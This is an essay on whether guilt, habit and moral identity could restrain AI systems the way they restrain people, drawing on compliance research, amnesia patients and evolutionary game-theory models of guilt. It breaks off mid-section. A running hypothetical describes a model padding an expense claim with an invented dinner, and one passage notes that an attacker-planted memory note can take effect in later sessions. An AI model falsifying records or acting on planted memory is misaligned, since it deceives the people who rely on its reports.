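# Memory, continuity and social ties as limits on guilt, habit and identity in AI systems

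## How guilt, habit and identity keep people compliant, and what persists in a deployed model

People keep many rules when nobody is checking. Psychologists attribute much of this to guilt, habit, and people's sense of themselves as honest. Anything that makes an agent keep a rule is called a compliance mechanism, and these three work mainly from within rather than through threat. AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text or actions) now do work governed by many of the same rules. Whether anything in them can play the part that guilt or habit plays in a person is an open question.

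Suppose an employee once added a forty-dollar dinner that never took place to an expense claim, and nobody noticed. Years later, the employee still thinks of it now and then, usually while filling in the same form, and has not done it again. Now suppose a company uses a language model to prepare expense claims, and last spring the model added the same dinner to a similar claim. The company starts the model afresh for every claim, so the model preparing today's claim has no memory of the dinner that could make it uncomfortable.

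### Why people obey when the risk is low

If research on law-abiding behaviour is a guide, fear of being caught explains little of the employee's later honesty. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people comply less because they fear punishment than because they regard legal authorities as legitimate and generally fair. The underlying study compared people's estimates of the risk of punishment with their belief that the authorities are entitled to obedience, and with their own view of whether the forbidden act is wrong. According to Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), morality had the strongest effect on everyday compliance, legitimacy came second, and perceived risk had the weakest effect.

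Later research is mostly consistent with that picture. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for policymakers, Tyler (2024) concludes that deterrence works but that its effects are small. In Robert MacCoun's work on drug laws, for instance, differences in perceived risk explain about five percent of the variance in drug use. The likelihood of punishment matters more than its speed, and its severity matters least. A risk also seems to have little or no influence on what people do if they think its likelihood is below about 30 percent. Most people who pad an expense claim presumably think their chances of being caught are well below 30 percent.

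The legal scholar Yuval Feldman, in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, cautions that morality looks important in many studies but shows no advantage in field experiments. In one of these, Barak Ariel sent taxpayers warning letters, some with moral arguments and some with threats of penalties, and neither kind significantly improved tax reporting. That result seems to count against moral appeals as a policy tool more than against Tyler's ranking, since a letter is unlikely to change what a taxpayer already believes to be wrong. Feldman also argues that inner motivation is hard to define and harder to observe, so the chapter counts compliance as internal if it happens where no monitoring exists. The employee passes that test, and the model may too on most days, so the mechanism behind the behaviour needs a closer look than the behaviour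 itself.

### Guilt, before and after the act

Guilt is a bad feeling about something one has done or is thinking of doing. Psychologists usually distinguish it from shame by its object. *When style meets strategy*, a 2026 study of emotional style, repeats the standard wording from earlier work, in which guilt amounts to "I did something bad" and shame to "I am a bad person". In *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Sznycer argues instead that shame guards against losing value in other people's eyes, while guilt corrects for giving too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters to the wrongdoer. Guilt, unlike shame, therefore arises reliably even when only the wrongdoer knows. Sznycer remarks that someone who felt shame but no guilt about infidelity might go ahead with it and hide it.

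Guilt comes too late to affect the act that caused it, but *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2007) argues that it can prevent the next one through a feedback loop. When a person does something that distresses a friend, guilt makes them go over what happened and how it might have gone otherwise. They draw a lesson from this, often in the form of an if-then rule (if there is no receipt, leave the item off). They remember the lesson together with an "affective residue", an association between that kind of act and feeling bad. In a similar situation later, the residue produces a quick twinge, which is enough to mark the act as a bad idea without a second bout of full guilt.

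The loop also requires that people cannot directly control their guilt. Baumeister and colleagues argue that if people could stop feeling guilty by an act of will, they would have little need to change their behaviour to avoid it.

Guilt can be retrospective or anticipated, and the two kinds make different demands on memory. Retrospective guilt is guilt over a past act, and it prompts confession, repair or change. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) describes a study in which people wrote about a time they had felt guilty; 40 percent reported learning a lesson from it, and a little over 20 percent reported changing their later behaviour. Anticipated guilt is the expectation of feeling guilty. Ent and Baumeister regard it as the more useful kind because it can restrain people before they act.

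Some people anticipate guilt much more than others. Taya Cohen, Nazli Turan and A.T. Panter measure this tendency with four questions that ask people to imagine how they would feel after a misdeed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Guilty*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people with higher scores are less likely to lie for money or cheat in negotiations. They also steal fewer office supplies, which is about the closest behavior in this research to padding an expense claim. The same researchers class some 30 to 40 percent of the adults they surveyed as low in guilt proneness, so many employees who file honest claims must have some other reason for doing so.

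Only retrospective guilt plainly needs a memory of the deed, since people cannot confess to inventing a dinner on a claim if they do not know they did it. It is less clear whether anticipated guilt needs one. Just thinking about a possible violation can bring on guilt, according to *Mask wearing as a prosocial behavior* (2025), so a person who has never padded a claim can still expect to feel bad about doing so. In the feedback loop, present guilt is left over from an earlier wrong, so it depends on some kind of memory. People with amnesia offer a way to find out whether that memory has to be one a person can recall and describe.

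In another study that Ent and Baumeister cite, 93 percent of more than a hundred accounts of guilt involved someone close to the writer, and only one involved a stranger. The finding on office supplies suggests that people also feel guilty about breaking impersonal rules, such as those of an accounts department, though perhaps less strongly. People can therefore feel guilty without an audience, but guilt seems to require someone whose welfare matters to them.

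### Habit and moral identity

People can follow a rule out of habit without feeling anything about it. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, define habit by how people learn and perform it. Repeating a response in the same setting links the two in memory, until the setting alone brings the response to mind, even when the response no longer serves the person's goals. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others, though it was stale and they disliked it. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they left most of the popcorn uneaten.

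Much of everyday behavior is habitual. When people recorded once an hour what they were doing, about 43 percent of their actions were things they did almost daily, usually in the same context. Wood and Rünger also describe a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which people's intentions were good predictors of occasional acts, such as getting a flu shot, but weaker predictors of acts that people can repeat regularly, such as wearing a seat belt. When a driver buckles up without thinking, the police and conscience have little to do with it, and much the same is true of an employee who has attached the receipt to every claim for ten years. Habit can preserve bad conduct just as reliably, and the popcorn study suggests that a change of setting can break good habits.

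Habits form slowly, as repetition "incrementally tunes" the processes of procedural memory (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006, *Habits a repeat performance*). *The Phenomenology of Habits* notes that psychologists traditionally define this kind of memory without reference to any conscious representation of the experiences that formed it, so the ten-year employee can have the habit without remembering any of those receipts.

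Moral identity is the place that being moral has in a person's self-image. It produces compliance because people lose self-respect when they act against that self-image. *'This will bring shame on our nation'*, a study of collective action, describes earlier theories in which people expect self-respect from acting morally and self-contempt from acting immorally. The wish to avoid self-contempt holds them back. This is close to anticipated guilt, and researchers do not always separate the two, but it is useful to distinguish guilt about a particular act from a concern with what kind of person one is. An employee who thinks "I don't do that sort of thing" can decide about the forty-dollar dinner without weighing anything.

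Guilt, habit and identity also reinforce one another. Wood and Rünger report that when people do something often, they tend to infer that they meant to do it. A habit of making honest claims can therefore give a person evidence that they are honest. Guilt prompts apologies and amends, which restore moral identity after a lapse, according to *Moral emotions in mental health* (2026).

Theories of guilt disagree about whether self-evaluation or concern for the other person comes first, and the answer matters for AI systems. In what Sznycer calls attributional theories, guilt arises when something a person did clashes with who they want to be. An agent with no stable self-image would then lack the basis for guilt. Sznycer's own evolutionary account makes the other person central and treats self-evaluation as a means to an end. On that account, an agent with little self-image might still have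 the basis for guilt if it gives weight to someone else's welfare.

### The four supports

Behind these mechanisms stand conditions that human beings nearly always meet and so seldom notice. Four matter here.

Lasting memory comes in several kinds. Episodic memory is memory of events as things one lived through. Semantic memory is memory of facts, including facts about oneself, without reliving any event. Procedural memory is memory for skills and habits, which shows in performance rather than recollection.

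One continuous life means that the same individual acts, later remembers the act, and faces the next choice. Standing among peers is a reputation with others one will keep dealing with. Personal vulnerability means having something of one's own to lose, such as money, liberty, a friendship or peace of mind. Ordinary deterrence depends almost entirely on personal vulnerability. A fine deters only an agent with sanction sensitivity, which means the agent changes its conduct because a penalty would make it worse off.

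| Support | Anticipated guilt | Retrospective guilt | Habit | Moral identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | In part: of the rule and of how guilt feels, perhaps not of any one deed | Yes, of the deed | Yes, but procedural memory is enough | Yes, at least of facts about oneself |
| One continuous life | Yes: the one deciding expects to have the feeling | Yes: the one who acted has the feeling | Yes, while the habit forms | Yes: the picture is of one person over time |
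| Standing among peers | No audience, but someone whose welfare counts | No audience, but someone whose welfare counts | No | Disputed |
| Personal vulnerability | Yes: the expected feeling must be unpleasant | Yes, and the feeling must resist the will | No, though rewards help the habit form | Yes: self-respect is at stake |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. There is direct experimental evidence on whether guilt needs an audience and on how habits form. The row on one continuous life is mostly inference, because everyone in these studies had one body and one biography, and the researchers did not vary that. A further column, for AI systems, stays blank until the evidence on them is available.

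### What lasts in a deployed model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights are the nearest thing a model has to procedural memory. Training changes them through a very large number of small adjustments, much as repetition builds a habit, and produces a disposition without any recollection of how it formed. Once a company deploys the model, the weights normally stay fixed and every conversation uses the same ones, so making honest claims doesn't strengthen the model's disposition the way each honest claim slightly strengthens an employee's habit.

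Each running copy of the model is an instance, which usually handles one conversation or task. An instance has only the weights and its context window, which is the text it can read while it works, including the conversation so far. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that language model agents are not "normal" agents, describe the models themselves as stateless, meaning they keep no record of one exchange when the next begins. A chat seems continuous because the software feeds the earlier text back in with each new message. So in last spring's session, the instance that invented the dinner could read its own claim for as long as the session ran, and could have corrected it five messages later.

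*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep records between tasks, says that an agent usually finishes a task, resets and discards whatever it learned. The survey notes that this is convenient for engineers because it makes the past irrelevant. The agent is well behaved if its current instructions are clean and its current actions are authorised. Guilt over past actions cannot restrain such an agent, because it keeps no memory of them. The company may keep a log of the session, but the log has no effect on what the model does next unless it is put back into a context window.

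Agent memory changes this. It consists of notes or records outside the weights, which software reads back into the context window in later sessions. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the arrangement down compactly:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the system samples the agent's action $a_t$ from the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ that the model assigns to the possible actions. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights $\theta$, a standing instruction $\mathcal{I}$, the agent's current observation $o_t$, and $m_t$, the notes that the software has retrieved from the memory store $\mathcal{M}$ because they seem relevant to $o_t$. Without agent memory, $m_t$ is empty. Since $\theta$ does not change during deployment, last spring's dinner can affect today's claim only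 if $\mathcal{M}$ contains a record of it and the search finds that record, or if somebody has rewritten $\mathcal{I}$ because of it.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can fill its memory store. Plain storage records what happened. In "reflection", the system reviews a finished task and files a critique or correction. In "experience", it condenses many similar tasks into general rules. Reflection looks much like the middle of Baumeister's loop: an act, a review of what went wrong, a lesson on file, and the lesson's return when a similar case comes up. Two parts of the human loop have no obvious counterpart. The formula doesn't require the stored lesson to carry an unpleasant feeling, and the lesson isn't beyond control, since whoever runs the system can delete it (and so, in some designs, can the agent). A note that reads "do not invent dinners" may still work perfectly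 well as an instruction. Whether that amounts to guilt or replaces it is a separate question.

Ding and colleagues warn that a stored summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search happens to favour it, and that a false note an attacker plants in one session can take effect long after that session has ended. The things they count as persistent also include lists of open commitments, permissions, and login credentials that may keep granting access after the user meant them to lapse. The 435 works they examined focus more on gathering and retrieving such records than on correcting them or giving them up.

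Unlike a person, a model can run as thousands of instances at once, all on the same weights. No instance has access to what another is doing unless software passes it along. If one of a thousand instances pads an expense claim, the other 999 share every disposition that led to it but have no record of the act. The same input can produce different outputs, so another instance given the same claim might not have padded it.

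The surrounding software holds all this together, and an operator can use it to replace any part. The operator can move the notes to a newer model, rewrite the standing instruction, wipe the memory but keep the name, or run two agents with different names on the same weights. Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity, keeping one identity within a single run, from persistence, keeping it across runs. They say a body and a unified mind anchor human identity, while stable institutions such as the law anchor the identity of corporations, which have no body. An agent that runs on a language model has neither kind of anchor by default, and how much it seems to be the same agent tomorrow depends a good deal on how someone selects and summarises the text it receives.

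### Four things that "the AI" can mean

"The AI padded the claim" is therefore ambiguous. "The AI" may mean the instance that did the padding, which ended when the session closed. If blame requires someone who can remember the act and answer for it, that instance was a candidate for blame only until then, perhaps for a few minutes.

It may refer to the weights, which affected how likely the act was and are still in use. Retraining them could remove the tendency from every copy at once, which has no equivalent among employees. But the weights hold no record of the dinner.

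When people talk about an AI system, they often mean its persona, the character that the model presents, such as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Something like moral identity would be found in the persona, since honesty can be part of a character. The persona can outlast a change of weights if the developer trains the next model to have the same character, and thousands of instances can present it at once. But every instance starts out with the description "an honest assistant", whatever earlier instances did, whereas an employee's view of themselves as honest rests partly on what they have done.

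Finally, the sentence may refer to a named agent together with its memory. A long-running agent works under one name for days or months, with stored notes linking its sessions, so it comes closest to the employee. The padded claim can stay on its record, and customers or other agents can hold the claim against the name, though this means less when a new name is easy to get. Whether it remains a single agent still depends on how someone has set it up. If the operator replaces the model but keeps the name and notes, the agent will read in its own memory about a dinner that the previous model invented.

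## People with amnesia: which moral capacities survive the loss of memory

Suppose a head injury destroyed the employee's memory of the invented dinner and of every other event in their life. Some philosophers and psychologists would expect the employee to lose much more than memories. In their view, a person who can neither remember the past nor imagine the future lives in a permanent present, and may no longer count as a self or an agent. If they are right, a model that forgets every session is unlikely to be capable of guilt or to have a moral identity.

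In *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed testing such claims on people with episodic amnesia, who have lost episodic memory but kept much of the rest. In *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, he complained that people repeated such claims as if they were findings, although nobody had tested what these patients know about time.

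One person who has a capacity without episodic memory is enough to refute the claim that the capacity requires it. A single patient is usually weak evidence in psychology, but it suffices here because the claim allows no exceptions.

It refutes only the claim that episodic memory is necessary, though, and episodic memory may still help. *Morality across time*, a set of studies from 2026, found that people's memories of their own lives support moral representations more reliably than their imagined futures do. That finding is compatible with a patient managing without either. A person might also need episodic memory to acquire a capacity but not to keep it. Most of the patients below lost their memories as adults, so they are much better evidence about keeping capacities than about acquiring them.

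### Character, skill and self-knowledge

The best-known test case is K.C. (Kent Cochrane), a Canadian who had a motorcycle accident in 1981, at 30. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reviews three decades of research on him and describes his brain after his death. The accident destroyed most of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain. People need this structure to remember events. He still had average intelligence and conversed well, but he couldn't relive any event from his past or imagine one in his future. He could name the people in old family photographs but couldn't recall any occasion he had spent with them.

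The accident also changed his character. K.C. had been an extrovert who stayed out late in bars and took risks. Afterwards he was polite, friendly and rather reserved, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, a 2012 study of amnesic patients' close relationships. His new character then stayed steady, so its stability cannot have depended on his remembering how he had behaved the week before.

K.C. also knew what he was like. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own personality traits, his ratings were much like his mother's ratings of him, and they fitted his quieter personality after the injury. Gao and colleagues list this self-knowledge among the few things he learned after the injury. He had evidently updated his view of himself without remembering any of the conduct that showed he had changed.

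Two other cases support this. After a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen, D.B., a 79-year-old man, could not recall a single thing he had ever done. He rated his own traits twice, and his answers were consistent and largely matched his daughter's ratings of him. W.J., a student with a head injury, had temporarily lost all memory of her first semester at university when researchers first asked her to rate herself. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* reviews these studies and reports their surprising conclusion that losing episodic memory has no real effect on how patients evaluate themselves.

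I would not put too much weight on the agreement with relatives, since K.C.'s mother may well have told him what he was like. But he would still know it as a fact about himself, and moral identity seemed to require only semantic memory.

Some philosophers identify the self with a life story, and the evidence on whether people with amnesia can construct stories has shifted. K.C. could not fill in the details even of fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well, which suggested that he could not build a narrative of any kind. The later study *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* concluded that people with this condition can still construct narratives, so trouble supplying details may explain the earlier failures.

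Skills and habits survive best. H.M. (Henry Molaison) lost the ability to form new memories of events in 1953, when the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. He later learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and got better at it from day to day while insisting that he had never tried it before. K.C. could still play chess and the piano, and he learned to work with a computer through prompts that his teachers gradually withdrew. These patients show that habit needs only procedural memory, as theory predicts.

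The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin described H.M. as courteous and altruistic, with "high moral standards" for his own conduct. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, repeats Corkin's account and fairly calls it anecdotal. In one anecdote, Corkin asked H.M. about his surgeon, Scoville, and H.M. replied that what Scoville had learned from him had helped other people, and that he was glad. H.M. must have learned after the operation that his case had helped others.

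K.C. was not reckless about the future either. When he chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, he discounted the later reward within the range of healthy controls and, like most people, less steeply when the sums were large. In a card game that made no demands on memory, he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk. Gao and colleagues caution that he may have reached these choices differently from other people, since he could not picture himself spending the money. Even if he did, his choices are evidence against the claim that prudence requires episodic memory.

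### Regret, shame and guilt

Guilt is a harder case because it seems to require the thought that one did a particular thing and could have done otherwise. K.C. reported no regrets, as one would expect of a man who could not recall his past acts. But many people with excellent memories also report none, so his answer is weak evidence that guilt depends on memory.

In an abstract for a workshop at Washington University in St. Louis, Craver describes later work with the neuropsychologist R. Shayna Rosenbaum that found evidence that people with episodic amnesia feel pride, shame and regret, and that they understand these emotions. Craver takes this as a reason to doubt that such emotions are conceptually tied to episodic memory. The abstract lists guilt among the emotions to be investigated but not among those found. The omission may be an accident of wording, or it may reflect a real difference,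 since a person can be ashamed of what they are like from semantic memory alone, whereas guilt is about a deed. Regret is closer to guilt, because it too concerns something one did or failed to do.

How could anyone regret a deed they cannot remember? Presumably because somebody told them about it.

Beliefs acquired in this way can give a person some of what remorse requires, according to *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?*, a paper on remorse in offenders. Witnesses can give an offender good grounds for believing that he or she did the act, but may not be able to give grounds for believing that the offender was to blame, because blame often depends on what the person intended at the time. If the accounts department showed the amnesic employee the old claim, the employee could accept having filed it and still not know whether they had invented the dinner or confused two evenings.

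K.C.'s choices between gambles bear indirectly on anticipated guilt. He preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. He also preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a consistent chooser would not switch from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 one. Healthy people switch too, and one explanation is that they anticipate how much they would regret turning down a certain gain and then losing the gamble. So either K.C. could anticipate regret, or people switch for some other reason. Gao and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

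In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his palm while shaking hands with an amnesic woman. Later she refused his hand, although she could not recall the pinprick. This looks like the "affective residue" in Baumeister's account of guilt outlasting the memory of its cause. But the woman had learned to protect herself, which is very different from learning not to hurt others. Amnesic patients, including K.C., also do poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where players must learn over many rounds which decks of cards lose money. Amnesic patients may therefore learn from a sharp pain they cannot recall, but not from losses spread over many rounds.

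### Moral judgment after damage to the hippocampus

In three studies, amnesic patients responded to moral dilemmas, and the results conflict. In these dilemmas, a utilitarian answer accepts harm to one person to save more people, while a deontological answer rejects the harmful act whatever it would achieve.

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested five men with hippocampal damage and eleven healthy men as controls. In one scenario, a submarine captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured sailor who will die anyway. On 13 such dilemmas, the patients approved the harmful act 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for the controls. The patients' skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, was higher than the controls' in every type of scenario. The patients explained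 their answers almost entirely by gut feeling, while the controls said they had also pictured the scene and weighed the lives saved. The researchers infer that the patients could not imagine the good outcome vividly enough to overcome their initial revulsion.

Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found no such general pattern. K.C. was strongly utilitarian and explained each time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other patients were less extreme, and one leaned the other way. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of the wording, since Craver's group asked what is morally acceptable, which is a less emotional question than what the patient would do.

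Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested that kind of explanation by varying how personally they framed the question. The framing made no difference to patients or controls. The patients were again less willing than controls to accept the harmful act, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The patients also rated the acts as more emotionally intense than controls did.

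Two of the three studies find that amnesic patients are stricter than other people, and K.C. is the exception. A likely reason is the bruising that the post-mortem examination found in his orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. Damage in this area is known to make people more utilitarian. McCormick's patients had much less hippocampal damage than K.C. Their hippocampi were only about 12 to 17 percent smaller than the controls', while his had shrunk by 83 percent on one side and 91 percent on the other. They still recalled many details of their lives, though fewer than healthy people did, so they cannot show what a complete loss of episodic memory does.

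The easier scenarios in McCormick's study are more relevant to expense claims than the submarine scenario. In one, you must decide whether to leave a bleeding hiker by the road to protect your car's leather seats. The patients rejected every selfish act of this kind, and the controls rejected nearly all of them. The groups also did not differ on milder scenarios, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet. These results do not suggest that losing memories weakens a person's scruples, although the questions were hypothetical and people do not always act as they answer.

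### Remembering as a way to settle what people owe

If character, prudence and scruples can survive without episodic memory, it may serve some other purpose. In *Why Do We Remember?*, Mahr and Csibra (2016) argue that this purpose is communication. People remember an event as something they experienced first-hand, so they know which claims about the past they can personally vouch for. "I remember that we turned the oven off" is more reassuring than "the oven is off" because the speaker has staked their reputation as an informant on it.

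This matters most for promises and debts. In Mahr and Csibra's example, Susan promises to meet Alan outside the cinema at eight. The promise leaves no physical trace, so it lasts only in their minds and those of any witnesses. If Susan doesn't turn up, Alan can point to the conversation in which she promised. A simpler mental record of who owes what to whom would be enough to keep track of obligations, but not to argue about them. People use written contracts and public promises partly to make up for the weakness of private memory.

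On this account, an amnesic employee who was told they owed forty dollars could repay it, but could not contest the debt or explain how the mistake came about. Memory loss affects accountability to other people more than it affects restraint. K.C.'s life loosely fits this account. He understood other people's thoughts and feelings as well as controls did, yet he had a small social circle after the accident, which researchers attributed to his inability to form new memories.

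Mahr and Csibra's hypothesis about the function of memory rests largely on errors that healthy people make, and they did not test it on patients. Some of these errors also suggest that memory is a less reliable support for guilt than it may seem. Healthy people forget their own moral violations more readily than their good behaviour, a tendency known as "unethical amnesia". This fits Mahr and Csibra's hypothesis, since a flattering memory makes it easier to persuade others.

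### How far a model instance resembles an amnesic patient

An instance that starts work on a new expense claim somewhat resembles K.C. It has general knowledge and skills, its trained dispositions are roughly like habits, and it has no record of earlier claims. But unlike K.C., who could not hold on to new events, it can keep track of events within a session through its context window. Between sessions, it is more limited than K.C. or H.M., because they slowly learned from practice they could not recall, and it cannot do this while its weights are fixed.

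The patients also each had one body. K.C., who waited for a larger reward, would be the one to spend it, and the McCormick patients who refused to harm anyone described a gut reaction that showed up on their skin. The patients had lost much of their lasting memory, but each still had one continuous life and was personally vulnerable. Their cases therefore show that some capacities can survive without episodic memory when those other supports are in place. They provide no evidence that the same capacities would survive in something that lacked all these supports.

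K.C.'s relatives knew his history and could remind him of things, so some of what looks like his own steadiness may have depended on them. An AI instance without such help is less likely to be as steady. Other people can supply patients with some of the facts they no longer remember, and stored notes might do the same for a model. But guilt also seems to require caring about someone's welfare. Patients care about the familiar people who look after them, while an instance may be dealing with a stranger.

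K.C. had thirty years to learn right from wrong while his memory still worked, and H.M. had more than twenty-five. Their cases therefore cannot show that anyone could acquire a conscience without remembering. This difference matters most for the comparison with AI models, because a model acquires its dispositions in training, without a remembered life.

People who have had amnesia since around birth are a slightly closer comparison to AI systems. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports that these patients typically have relatively preserved semantic memory, although they never had a normal hippocampus to learn with. A person can evidently learn many facts without ordinary memory of their own life. This does not show whether they can acquire scruples in the same way. Even if they can, these patients grew up in one body, among other people who remembered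 what the patients had done.

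## Guilt in simulated populations

The amnesia cases leave open what guilt needs to develop. Some computer scientists have studied that question by writing guilt into short programs, which contain only what the programmer puts in them. They work in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors spread through a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well.

Guilt is a puzzle in studies of simulated populations because it puts those who feel it at a disadvantage to those who don't. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) asked how guilt could survive despite this disadvantage. Their programs "feel" guilt only in the sense that they subtract points from their own score.

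### The score, the counter and the threshold

The programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In the main numerical example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2. In a single round, defecting scores better whatever the partner does. But each pair plays ten rounds, and two players who cooperate in every round earn 10 points each.

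Every player has a fixed guilt threshold $G$ and a guilt level $g$, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the player does something it counts as wrong. When $g$ reaches $G$, the player loses $\gamma$ from its payoff. This loss represents an apology or self-punishment, and the partner gains nothing from it. Some players then switch to cooperating, while others keep defecting and keep losing $\gamma$. Pereira and colleagues mostly compare two extremes: players with $G = 0$, who lose $\gamma$ after their first wrong, and players with an infinite threshold, who never do. The guilty strategies all begin with a defection, so the model is mainly about guilt that prevents a second offence, not a first.

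An earlier design for battlefield robots, by Ronald Arkin and a colleague, used a similar counter. A guilt value rises after each wrongful use of lethal force, and the robot can no longer fire once the value reaches a threshold. However, the robot loses no payoff and has no partner who might respond.

In the evolutionary model, strategies spread by imitation. A player with average score $f_A$ adopts the strategy of another player, with average score $f_B$, with probability

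$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much the difference in scores matters, and the main results use $\beta = 1$. A player has a 50 percent chance of copying when the scores are equal and about an 88 percent chance when 2 points behind. Players occasionally try a strategy at random, so a lost strategy can come back. A strategy that lowers its user's score too much tends to die out, even if it greatly benefits everyone else.

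### How defectors exploit a guilty player

Suppose guilt takes 1.1 points from a player's score, and a guilty player meets an unemotional defector, who never feels guilt. Both defect in the first round and score nothing. The guilty player then loses 1.1 points to guilt and cooperates in the nine remaining rounds. In each of those rounds, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 2. The guilty player ends with −10.1 points and the defector with 18.

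Reducing the penalty for feeling guilty does not help much, since the guilty player would lose 9 points even with no penalty. Pereira and colleagues found that defectors take over the population at every penalty level when players feel guilty regardless of what their partners do. Later work calls this kind of guilt non-social.

A player with social guilt feels guilty about defecting only if the partner cooperated, or defected and visibly took a penalty for it. Against an unemotional defector, a player with social guilt sees no sign of guilt, takes no penalty and keeps defecting, so both finish on 0. Two players with social guilt each defect once, take a penalty of 1.1 and then cooperate for nine rounds. The totals below follow from the 2017 payoffs.

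| Pairing over ten rounds, guilt cost 1.1 | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social guilt, reforms, against an unemotional defector | −10.1 | 18 |
| Social guilt, reforms, against an unemotional defector | 0 | 0 |
| Social guilt, reforms, against another of the same kind | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Social guilt, reforms, against a player who pays but never reforms | −10.1 | 7 |

The last row shows why guilt needs a large enough penalty. A player who shows guilt but keeps defecting can still gain 18 points by exploiting a reformed partner. But it loses points for guilt after every round, 11 in total, so it keeps only 7, which is less than a reformed player earns with another reformed player. If the penalty were 0.5 points per round, it would keep 13, and feigning guilt would be a very successful strategy.

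Guilt can also cost too much. The one payment that a reforming player makes must be worth less than the nine rounds of cooperation it buys. If $c$ is the cost of cooperating, $b$ the benefit to the partner and $\Omega$ the number of rounds, reforming players with social guilt hold their own against both kinds of defector when

$$c < \gamma < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

With the numbers above, the guilt cost must lie between 1 and 9. A higher threshold narrows the range, because players defect for more rounds before they reform. At $G = 3$ the upper limit falls to 6, and at $G = 8$ no guilt cost works.

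These limits come from contests between two strategies at a time. They are tighter when all the strategies compete in one population, where social guilt was the most common strategy only for guilt costs between about 1.0 and 1.5, or up to about 5 if the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) explains that at higher costs, players who always cooperate tend to displace the guilt-prone ones because they never incur the cost of guilt. Defectors then displace the cooperators, who have no defence against them.

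### Neighbours, and the price of watching them

The 2017 population was well mixed, so anyone could meet anyone, and players could see a partner's guilt at no cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues changed both conditions. Their players with social guilt incur an extra social cost, $\gamma_s$, for the effort of reading the partner. Six strategies compete: always cooperating, always defecting, and four guilty strategies that differ in whether the guilt is social and whether the player reforms.

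In a well-mixed population with the payoffs above, reforming players with social guilt have an advantage over unemotional defectors only if $\gamma + 11\gamma_s < 9$. The social cost has such a large effect because a player must observe a defector in all ten rounds, but a partner of its own kind only once. Any social cost also starts a cycle. Players with non-social guilt avoid this cost and displace those with social guilt, and defectors then exploit them. Social guilt returns if its cost is low enough, but non-social guilt never becomes established.

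The results change when players meet only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8, provided that watching was free or nearly free. Even non-social guilt survived there in modest numbers. Other simulations used networks of 1,000 players in which a few members have very many connections, as in many real social networks. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, non-social guilt became common in these networks at nearly every combination of costs tested. Guilty players there cluster with cooperators and with each other, which shields them from defectors.

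This helps explain why people feel guilty about things nobody else knows of. Such guilt is close to the models' non-social guilt, which does badly among strangers but can last among a fairly stable set of neighbours.

In *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, a Science News report on the 2025 study, Cimpeanu suggests that people may find it easier to trust an AI agent that seems to think as they do. He also expects that the functional side of emotions could emerge in groups of AIs that can mutate or reprogram themselves. The researchers put the guilty strategies into the simulations at the start and tested only whether they would last, so the simulations are not evidence for this second idea.

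### Why a free apology fails

The 2017 model assumes that players can tell when a partner has paid. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), by the philosophers Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor, drops this assumption. In its model, players sometimes defect by accident, and an unforgiving partner would then defect for the rest of the game. Guilt-prone players apologise after an accident and accept apologies from others. Fakers always defect and always apologise.

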